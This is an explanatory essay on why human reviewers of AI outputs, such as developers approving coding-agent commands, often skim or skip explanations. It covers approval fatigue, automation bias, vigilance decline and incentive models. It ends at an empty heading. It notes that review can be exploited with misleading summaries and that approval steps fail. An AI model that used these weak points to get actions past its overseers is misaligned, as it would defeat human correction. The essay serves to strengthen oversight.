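# Designing AI explanations for overseers who are unmotivated to read them

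## What an overseer is asked to do, and what low engagement means

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, with the power to stop or correct it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as deliberate work that must be assigned to someone, and they judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Designers usually give overseers information to help them judge, such as the system's reasons or a confidence score, but many overseers barely look at it. Psychologists described an early form of this problem in aviation, before today's AI existed.

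A typical case now involves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in manual mode, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Suppose a developer has set such an agent to repair a failing program. The agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", an example command from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and explains that the project's components need installing. She has approved about forty requests since lunch, and all of them were fine. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script, and neither the command nor the reason shows what that code is. Reading the script would take her perhaps two minutes. This is the request's verification cost, the time and mental effort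 it takes to find out whether an AI output is right. Pressing "approve" takes less than a second, and more requests are waiting.

An overseer, or reviewer, is a person who must approve, reject, rate or correct what an AI system produces or proposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of the approval step in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the first, the person only confirms an action. In the second, the person takes back control, changes the details or adds information, and then lets the action run. A developer may also review code that an agent wrote, with the altered lines marked and a summary of the changes on top. A content moderator decides whether a post stays up after a classifier has flagged it, perhaps with the suspect phrase highlighted and the relevant rule beside it.

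Other reviewers sign off decisions about people. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software highlights suspected bleeding in CT scans of the head and gives a probability score, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, and that organisations deploying these systems must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Raters are further from any single decision. They state preferences between AI outputs, and developers use those preferences to train models, so the harm from a careless rating appears later, in the trained model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* describes this process and the errors that limited attention can introduce into it.

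All the aids in these examples are explanations in the broad sense of anything shown with an AI output to help a person judge it, such as reasons, highlighted evidence, sources, a confidence score or a plan. The system under review often produces the explanation, so the explanation can be wrong too. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the *Singapore Consensus* cites, expect attackers to exploit this with summaries that look harmless to reviewers who read no further.

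### Four ways for a review to fail

Suppose the script runs and deletes a customer database. There are at least four possible reasons the developer reviewing it didn't prevent this. She may have read the script but lacked the skill to understand it. She may have lacked time, because her employer expects her to review each request in three seconds. She may have objected but lacked the authority to stop the script, because her company lets the agent proceed once someone has logged the objection. Or she may have had the knowledge, the two minutes she needed and the power to refuse, but not made the effort to look before pressing "approve".

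*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar division. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and her options), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through, including staying attentive to the task) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Authority is roughly causal power, skill and time both contribute to epistemic access, and effort involves both self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who means well lacks self-control if she is exhausted. If she is rested but does not care, she lacks fitting intentions, and Sterz and colleagues count her as ineffective even if she meets every other condition.

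Both people show low engagement, which means spending less effort on a review than the review needs, whether from lack of motivation, fatigue, habit or a stable trait. Glancing at a command that lists the files in a folder doesn't count as low engagement, because a glance is enough. But a reviewer often cannot tell how much effort a request needs until she has spent some.

In practice, the failure of effort often starts as one of the other three. A reviewer whose refusals change nothing has little reason to form an opinion. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. The interviews and analysis in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Poor information also reduces effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of 290 user reports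 partly to the approval step. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

Overseers pay less attention as approval requests repeat, a decline usually called approval fatigue. In submissions to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named it as a core weakness of human approval. Its end point is rubber-stamping, where overseers approve requests without examining them.

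The four causes need different fixes. Training helps the developer who misread the script, but not the one who never opened it. A longer explanation might help the first developer and discourage the second further. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) likewise lists limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Motivation and character

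Sterz and colleagues define motivation as the set of internal and external factors that drive and direct a person's behaviour towards a goal. It varies with the situation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them, or once the system had done well a few times. Some knew they were checking less, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only after something had visibly gone wrong.

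Conscientiousness and need for cognition are traits, so they change much more slowly. Conscientious people are self-disciplined and orderly, and they make plans and follow them. Need for cognition, measured by questionnaire, is how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Someone can be high in one and low in the other, like a dutiful clerk who dislikes puzzles. Sterz and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that conscientious overseers keep their attention and good intentions better than others, but they did not test this.

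*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, contains evidence that low engagement depends on both situation and character. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the less careful code reviewers, the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If carefulness were a fixed trait, the careful code reviewers should have been clearly more careful about approving actions too.

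The freedom that developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1%. Developers who granted more freedom also tended to report more approvals without close review. This is some evidence of a personal style, but neither factor explains about 70% of the variation, and all the data are self-reported.

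Knowing about the risks does not seem to motivate people to review more closely. Of the developers in the survey who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

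An employer can try to raise motivation through pay, accountability or a more interesting job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely. But an employer can only select for traits or design around them. Designing around them means building a review that still catches faults when the reviewer doesn't want to read.

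### Overreliance, complacency, bias and the vigilance decrement

Researchers use four older terms for what goes wrong, often loosely.

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, pair it with under-reliance, which is rejecting an output that is right. They distinguish both behaviours from trust, which is an attitude, so a person can distrust a system and still accept its advice. In one task from the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, a coding agent writes a function to total a customer's charges, but the function ignores refunds. A programmer who hands that code over as finished has overrelied, whatever the reason. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and traced monitoring failures and biased decisions to it.

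Automation complacency is watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her, and Uber's design left emergency braking to the human operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the collision. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate measures against operator complacency as one contributing factor. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when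 other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other information, even though the person may be looking straight at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave some protection, and it is closer to skill than to effort, so low effort cannot be the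 whole explanation.

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same problem in people who supervise highly reliable systems for long periods. Their attention slips, and they become less sensitive to abnormal signals. Complacency often accompanies the decrement, but complacency depends on the system's good record while the decrement depends on time spent watching, so somebody who deeply distrusts the vehicles can still miss a warning in the third hour.

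### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the fault

The billing function that ignored refunds was one of six short programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues gave to 36 programmers, each working with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the visible automatic checks did not catch. The researchers measured three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful the programmers rated themselves. Behavioural oversight is what they observably did, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

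Programmers often did extra checks and felt confident in their code without fixing the defect. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, but fixed the defect in only 28. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of the loss happened between checking something and checking the right thing. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the billing error, and nor would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks the checks stayed generic, for instance a request that the agent "check" its own code. Programmers tested a risk connected with the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised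 it in 30 and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more by other routes.)

Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point higher on the five-point scale for the one they caught. Programmers also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Skill mattered too, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. In any single case, then, a missed defect or visible activity is only weak evidence of how careful someone was. These were brief laboratory exercises with planted errors, and the share of programmers who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate would change with a different set of errors.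 It is harder to attribute the gap between programmers' confidence and their results to the choice of tasks.

### Why an approval rate reveals so little

Organisations seldom have measurements like these. They do have a log of approvals, which gives them an approval rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer accepts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rate that high may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it isn't enough to establish it. The catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects, would be better evidence.

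Two reviewers each check the same 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. Reviewer A blocks all 20 dangerous requests and 280 harmless ones. Reviewer B blocks 3 dangerous requests and 297 harmless ones. Both reviewers block 300 requests and approve 9,700. The last two rows of the table add a reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who approves everything.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Approval rate | Catch rate | Dangerous requests let through |
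|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 280 | 97% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 3 | 297 | 97% | 15% | 17 |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 20 |

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks. Then

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

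With *d* at 0.002, moving *c* from 0 to 1 changes the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the rate depends on *f*, the reviewer's treatment of requests that were fine to begin with. So the perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than B, and a manager who ranked staff by refusal rate would put the perfect reviewer next to the one who never reads anything.

B is paying some attention, but too little for the job. Someone who blocked 300 requests at random would stop 0.6 dangerous ones on average, and would stop three or more only about one time in fifty.

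The catch rate is also flawed, since a reviewer who blocks everything scores 100%. Gaube and colleagues analyze monitoring using signal detection, the standard framework in psychology for separating a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to raise an alarm. This requires both *c* and *f*, as well as knowing which requests were dangerous. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the 17 that B let through. One way to get such a list is to mix items with known faults, called seeded checks, into the real queue.

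## Models of why a reviewer skips the explanation

On the cost-benefit account, a reviewer skips an explanation because the effort she saves seems to outweigh the risk of approving the output without reading it, and she would read it if that balance changed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe three options: rely on the AI, do the task alone, or verify the AI's answer, with the explanation's help if there is one. Each option has drawbacks, mainly time and mental effort, and benefits, such as pay or a sense of accomplishment. People tend to choose the option with the best balance, though they may weigh them subconsciously.

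An explanation changes this choice only if it makes verification cheaper, and often it doesn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to a task in which people judge the nutritional content of a photographed meal and the AI explains its answer by listing ingredients. Working through the ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the whole plate, so the list gives a reviewer no new reason to verify. They suggest that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because the tasks were like this one. (Their own experiments used mazes, where a highlighted route that cuts through a wall exposes a wrong answer.)

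*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. For example, if the coding agent gives its reason for running its setup script, the developer still has to spend two minutes reading the script. A list of the files the script would delete might cut that to a few seconds, if she had reason to trust the list.

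### The acceptance threshold

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned a simpler version of this choice into a formula. Their reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task herself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use the same model with a reward of any size. A correct final answer earns the reviewer a reward γ, a wrong one costs her a penalty β, and solving the task herself costs effort λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she is right with probability P_H if she solves it. Her expected payoffs are:

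accept: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β

solve: P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. Each contains −β, which cancels, leaving P_AI(γ + β) ≥ P_H(γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

accept when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the stakes γ + β are 10, the effort λ is 1 and she would be right 85% of the time. The threshold is 0.85 − 0.10, so she accepts an AI that is right only 75% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the AI makes ten more errors than she would. She loses 10 units on each, the missed reward plus the penalty, and the total of 100 units equals the effort she saves. Raising the stakes to 100 lifts the threshold to 84%, and doubling the effort at the original stakes lowers it to 65%.

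Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can overrely even when they are rational and perfectly informed, so they propose a bonus for correct independent work. The sum includes only the reviewer's own gains and losses. If most of the harm from a wrong answer falls on a patient or an employer, β is much smaller for her than for them.

Verification is missing from this version, and so is any role for an explanation. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who can also hand the task to the AI, check the result with as much effort as she chooses, and redo the task if she finds an error. Let *q* be the chance that her check finds an error when there is one, and *v* the cost of checking. In Holstein and colleagues' symbols, checking beats accepting unread when

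(1 − P_AI) × *q* × [(γ + β)P_H − λ] > *v*.

The term in brackets is the value of redoing a task that the AI got wrong, minus the effort of redoing it, which is 7.5 with the numbers above. If a check finds 60% of errors and the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worthwhile when it takes less than 1.125 units of effort, slightly more than doing the whole task. The limit falls to 0.225 units for an AI that is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.02 at 99.5%. An explanation that halves the effort of checking may therefore change a reviewer's behaviour when the AI is mediocre but not when it is excellent.

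Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in ability can determine whether a worker delegates every task to the AI or none, because in their model she does best at one of those extremes. Below a certain skill at finding errors, a worker who delegates does no checking at all. She is at least as well off as before the AI arrived, but her employer may be worse off.

### An audit model

Reviewers don't usually redo the work, and many face a penalty only if someone connects a failure to them. The following model is an illustration with invented figures. Reading an explanation pays only if

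error rate × chance that reading finds the error × chance that the employer traces a miss × penalty > cost of reading.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer who reads its explanations catches 60% of the errors, her employer traces 20% of misses to her, and each traced miss costs her $100. Her expected gain from reading one explanation is 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.2 × $100, or $0.06. If reading takes thirty seconds and her time is worth $40 an hour, she gives up about $0.33 of time. Even if the employer traced every miss, the gain would be only $0.30. When 20% are traced, reading is worth her time only if it takes less than about five and a half seconds.

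For the employer the sum looks quite different. If an undetected error costs the company $10,000, reading is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $30 per output. (A salaried reviewer doesn't pay the $0.33 herself, but she gives up whatever else she could have done with the half-minute.)

Raising the chance of tracing a miss takes work too. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, analyse workers who choose how much effort to put in, knowing that a supervisor may check them and impose a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. To keep the chance of a check at 20% as the workforce grows from ten to a thousand, the supervisor must check 200 workers instead of two. They propose a hierarchy in which each worker shares a task with every worker directly below them, so that most of the checking happens during ordinary work.

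### Why a more accurate AI weakens the motive to read

The gain from reading is proportional to the AI's error rate, and the cost of reading is not. With the other figures in the illustration unchanged, each improvement in the AI raises the penalty needed to make reading worthwhile:

| AI error rate | Expected gain from reading one explanation | Penalty at which reading breaks even |
|---|---|---|
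| 5% | $0.60 | $56 |
| 1% | $0.12 | $278 |
| 0.5% | $0.06 | $556 |
| 0.1% | $0.012 | $2,778 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in research summarised by Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A company may rationally respond by delaying a better AI, dropping the human check, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, even when the employer only spot-checks them, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. More elaborate formulas based on accuracy may slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

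They propose planting errors, so that the reward for effort depends on how often the employer plants them and not on how often the AI fails. They pay workers a bonus for each planted error corrected, but planting errors also works with the penalty in the audit model. If one request in 200 contains a planted error and the employer always knows when the reviewer misses it, the gain from reading rises from $0.06 to about $0.36, just above the cost. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

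When a more accurate AI weakens the reviewer's motive to read, more or fewer errors may get through. With a $100 penalty, the reviewer in the illustration reads only while the AI's error rate is above about 2.8%. At 4%, she reads and finds 60% of the errors, so 1.6% of outputs have errors she misses. At 2% or 1%, she doesn't read, so every error gets through. An improvement from 4% to 2% therefore raises the share of outputs with missed errors from 1.6% to 2%, while an improvement to 1% lowers it to 1%. In this example, improving on 4% lets more errors through only if the new error rate is between 1.6% and about 2.8%.

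*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) finds a similar dip for a different reason. In its model, workers divide limited effort between doing each project well and finishing more projects. When workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI raises their total output. When they overrate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers the total. The reviewer in the audit model doesn't overrate the AI. She stops reading because the company bears most of the loss from an error. Correcting beliefs about the AI would therefore help in Qi and Wang's model but not in the audit model.

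### Quick rules in place of calculation

Dual-process theory gives a reason to doubt that the reviewer weighs each case even roughly, as the models so far assume. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which relies on rules of thumb, from slow, deliberate thinking, which people use sparingly because it takes effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice and argue that people seldom think analytically about each recommendation and its explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and a rule about when to follow it, then apply the rule. Expertise is only a partial defence, because experts also depend on quick pattern-matching. On this view, the developer approves the setup script because the request looks like the forty before it, without weighing the script's risk.

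The theory also gives a reason why an explanation might make overreliance worse. A calculating reviewer would learn almost nothing from an unread explanation, but if people treat its mere presence as a sign of competence, they will be more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The classic demonstration is an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. With only five pages to copy, she got agreement from 60% of people when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

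Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a diet app for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who read explanations with no real content and four of the ten who read real ones. The two groups with explanations reported similar trust in the app. With groups this small, the difference in lunch choices could be due to chance. The empty explanations also said that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the people who followed the advice mentioned wanting the best result. They may have responded to that claim rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

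Two other experiments count against the idea that any explanation will persuade people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. A defender of dual-process theory can reply that the quick rule depends on how convincing an explanation looks. That fits the evidence better, but it means people take in at least some of the content.

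### Trying to check and still lapsing

In the limited-attention account, the reviewer wants to check every output and has good reason to, but her attention fails. She may look at the line that deletes a database without taking it in. The main reason to take this account seriously is the vigilance decrement, which can set in even when the stakes and the difficulty of each check stay the same. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks also supports it.

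A reviewer who is willing to read explanations can still miss errors when her attention lapses. Suppose she catches 60% of errors when she is fully attentive and none when she is not. If she is attentive for nine outputs in ten, she catches 54% of errors overall. If by late afternoon she is attentive for only half of them, she catches 30%, although she has opened every explanation and would honestly say that she read them all. Some formal models treat attention as scarce. Qi and Wang cite one by Boyacı and colleagues, in which machine advice can improve the accuracy of a person with limited cognitive capacity while changing the kinds of mistakes that person makes.

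A supporter of the cost-benefit account could say that fatigue just makes effort more burdensome, so λ rises through the day. The two accounts would then differ on whether a large enough payment could restore the lost attention.

### Where the predictions part

| Change | Cost-benefit account | Dual-process account | Limited-attention account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for correct decisions | More checking and less overreliance | Little change unless the pay makes people stop and think | More effort, but lapses continue |
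| Longer time on task | No change unless effort becomes costlier or the AI proves reliable | The habit of accepting grows with each good output | Catch rate falls, then recovers after rest |
| Easier explanations | Less overreliance, especially on hard tasks | Little benefit, and possibly more acceptance if they look more convincing | Some benefit, because there is less to read, but the decline continues |
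| A forced pause | More checking if it makes relying slower or leaves reviewers nothing better to do | More checking, because the pause interrupts the quick judgement | More checking only if the pause gives real rest |

Pay seems to be the cleanest test of motivation, but the result depends on whether researchers measure time spent or errors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi. They offered some students a bonus of up to $130, more than a typical month's income for them, and others up to $1.30. The larger bonus raised the time students spent by about 40%, but it clearly reduced errors on only one of six types of problem, in which the questions have a tempting wrong answer. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. Researchers and graduate-trained students who were asked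 to forecast the results had expected a much larger improvement.

Each account can explain part of this result. Students worked longer for more money, as the cost-benefit account predicts, and they improved on problems where the difficulty was resisting a first impression, as dual-process theory would suggest. On most of the problems, though, the obstacle seems to have been not knowing how to solve them, which none of the three accounts addresses. A reviewer who would recognise the fault if she looked should improve more with pay than these students did. Researchers who record only how long overseers spend could mistake longer reading for better detection.

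Forced pauses are a weaker test between the two accounts than they appear to be, because both predict that a pause will help. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people see a message that the AI is processing an image and wait 30 seconds for its answer. Dual-process theory predicts that the delay will give them time for deliberate thought. But Vasconcelos and colleagues read such devices as making it less worthwhile to rely on the AI, and someone who has to wait anyway can work on the problem without losing any time. A better test would let some reviewers handle other requests during the wait. If they stopped thinking about the problem as soon as they could use the time for something else, that would favour the cost-benefit account.

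The accounts can also be true of the same reviewer. She may have adopted a quick rule for cost-benefit reasons, because it saves effort, and then stopped weighing individual cases. The practical difference between the accounts is whether she would notice, and slow down, when one request in a familiar series carried much higher stakes.

### What the formulas can establish

The acceptance threshold shows that people can overrely on an AI without being careless, misinformed or biased. We can't tell from the formula alone whether it explains a particular reviewer's overreliance, because nobody observes λ directly and a large enough value will account for any approval. Someone who would be right 85% of the time and accepts an AI that is right 60% of the time fits the formula if λ is at least 2.5 in the earlier example. Researchers can test this account only if they measure effort separately, or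 change it and see whether behaviour changes too.

The formulas also rest on assumptions that may not hold in ordinary work. Bansal and colleagues assume that the AI's stated confidence matches its real accuracy and that the person is equally accurate on every case. If a reviewer does worst on the same cases as the AI, reading will help less than the formula implies. In the audit model, the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and never blocks a good output by mistake.

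Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on existing data to maximise the team's expected payoff, using a simulated user who followed the threshold rule exactly. For a simple model predicting deaths among hospital patients, the expected payoff rose by 0.066, but the payoff from the actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.80 to 0.765.

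## Experiments on watching for rare failures

Bansal and colleagues' simulated user never got tired or bored, as real people do. The vigilance decrement sets in even when no AI or explanation is involved. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked for research on why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a clock hand that moved one step each second, and had to press a button whenever it moved two steps instead. According to Gizmodo, this happened about twelve times in half an hour, which is about one in 150 movements. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

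*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly. A telephone call gives little rest, so exhaustion cannot be the whole cause. Urging may have failed because the watchers were already willing to try, but a few words of encouragement are also a weak way to raise motivation.

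Researchers still disagree about why watchers detect fewer signals over time. In signal detection terms, a watcher's sensitivity may fall, making it harder for her to tell signals from other events. Alternatively, her criterion may rise, meaning that she needs stronger evidence before she reports a signal, which reduces false alarms as well as detections. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a rising criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity.

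In the same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that watchers may stop looking for part of the time. This is hard to distinguish from lower sensitivity or a more cautious criterion. Suppose an attentive watcher detects 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 10% of other events. If she looks away half the time, those figures fall to 40% and 5%. The standard formulas then put her sensitivity at 1.4 instead of 2.1 and her criterion at 0.95 instead of 0.22, even though neither has changed when she is looking. A clearer explanation might help a reviewer whose sensitivity has dropped, but it won't help one who isn't looking.

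### Automation that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, the 40 participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had automation to rely on. In a flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction that the routine missed. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability.

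When monitoring was their only job, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So lack of skill can't explain why they missed so many when they had other jobs to do. They seem to have given their attention to the jobs that nobody else was doing. A developer who approves an agent's requests while thinking about her own part of the project is in much the same position.

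This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, rather than good automation with bad. It did not directly test whether people watch a better system less closely, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. The changes may have worked like Mackworth's telephone call, by giving people something new to notice every ten minutes.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it, so adding a second reviewer or a warning in the manual is an unreliable fix.

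### Faults that hardly ever appear

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, where the target appears only briefly, from screening tasks, such as reading mammograms, where the image remains until the viewer moves on. Watching for a double step of the clock hand is a vigilance task, since the step is over in a second. Reviewing an AI's output is closer to screening, because an approval request stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. People miss rare targets in screening tasks too.

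Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images of luggage in an artificial screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly stubborn.

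The rarity of each kind of target matters as well as the rarity of targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches, which came from a mobile game about airport screening. Players looked for 78 illegal items, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A code reviewer who reliably catches one common kind of bug may therefore miss another kind that she has almost never seen. (Players of a game lose nothing by missing a bomb, so the percentages themselves say little about professionals.)

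Part of the effect may be a sensible response to the odds. Someone who expects one weapon in a hundred bags should need stronger evidence that a dark shape is a weapon than someone who expects one in two, at least if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In real screening, a miss is usually far worse. In some experiments, people also miss targets because they get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too soon. People can easily make the same mistake with the "approve" button in a coding tool.

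Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether rarity makes people disengage. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate. For displays that contained a T, the best-fitting statistical model of accuracy included only mind wandering, not the rarity of the T. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because the best models fitted only slightly better than the others.

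There is reason to be more sceptical than they are. People can't know in advance whether the next display will contain a T, so if rarity makes minds wander, it should do so equally on displays with and without one. But the group with rare targets reported clearly more wandering only on displays that contained a T. Some people may have judged their attention by the result, since finding a T is good evidence of having looked for it. In that case, part of the apparent effect of wandering on misses is actually an effect of misses on reported wandering.

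On displays without a T, people took slightly longer when their minds had wandered. This matters to anyone who uses review time to measure effort, because reviewers may also take longer when they are distracted.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues later tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. The failure of forced slowing suggests that a compulsory delay may not be enough to make reviewers look.

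### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

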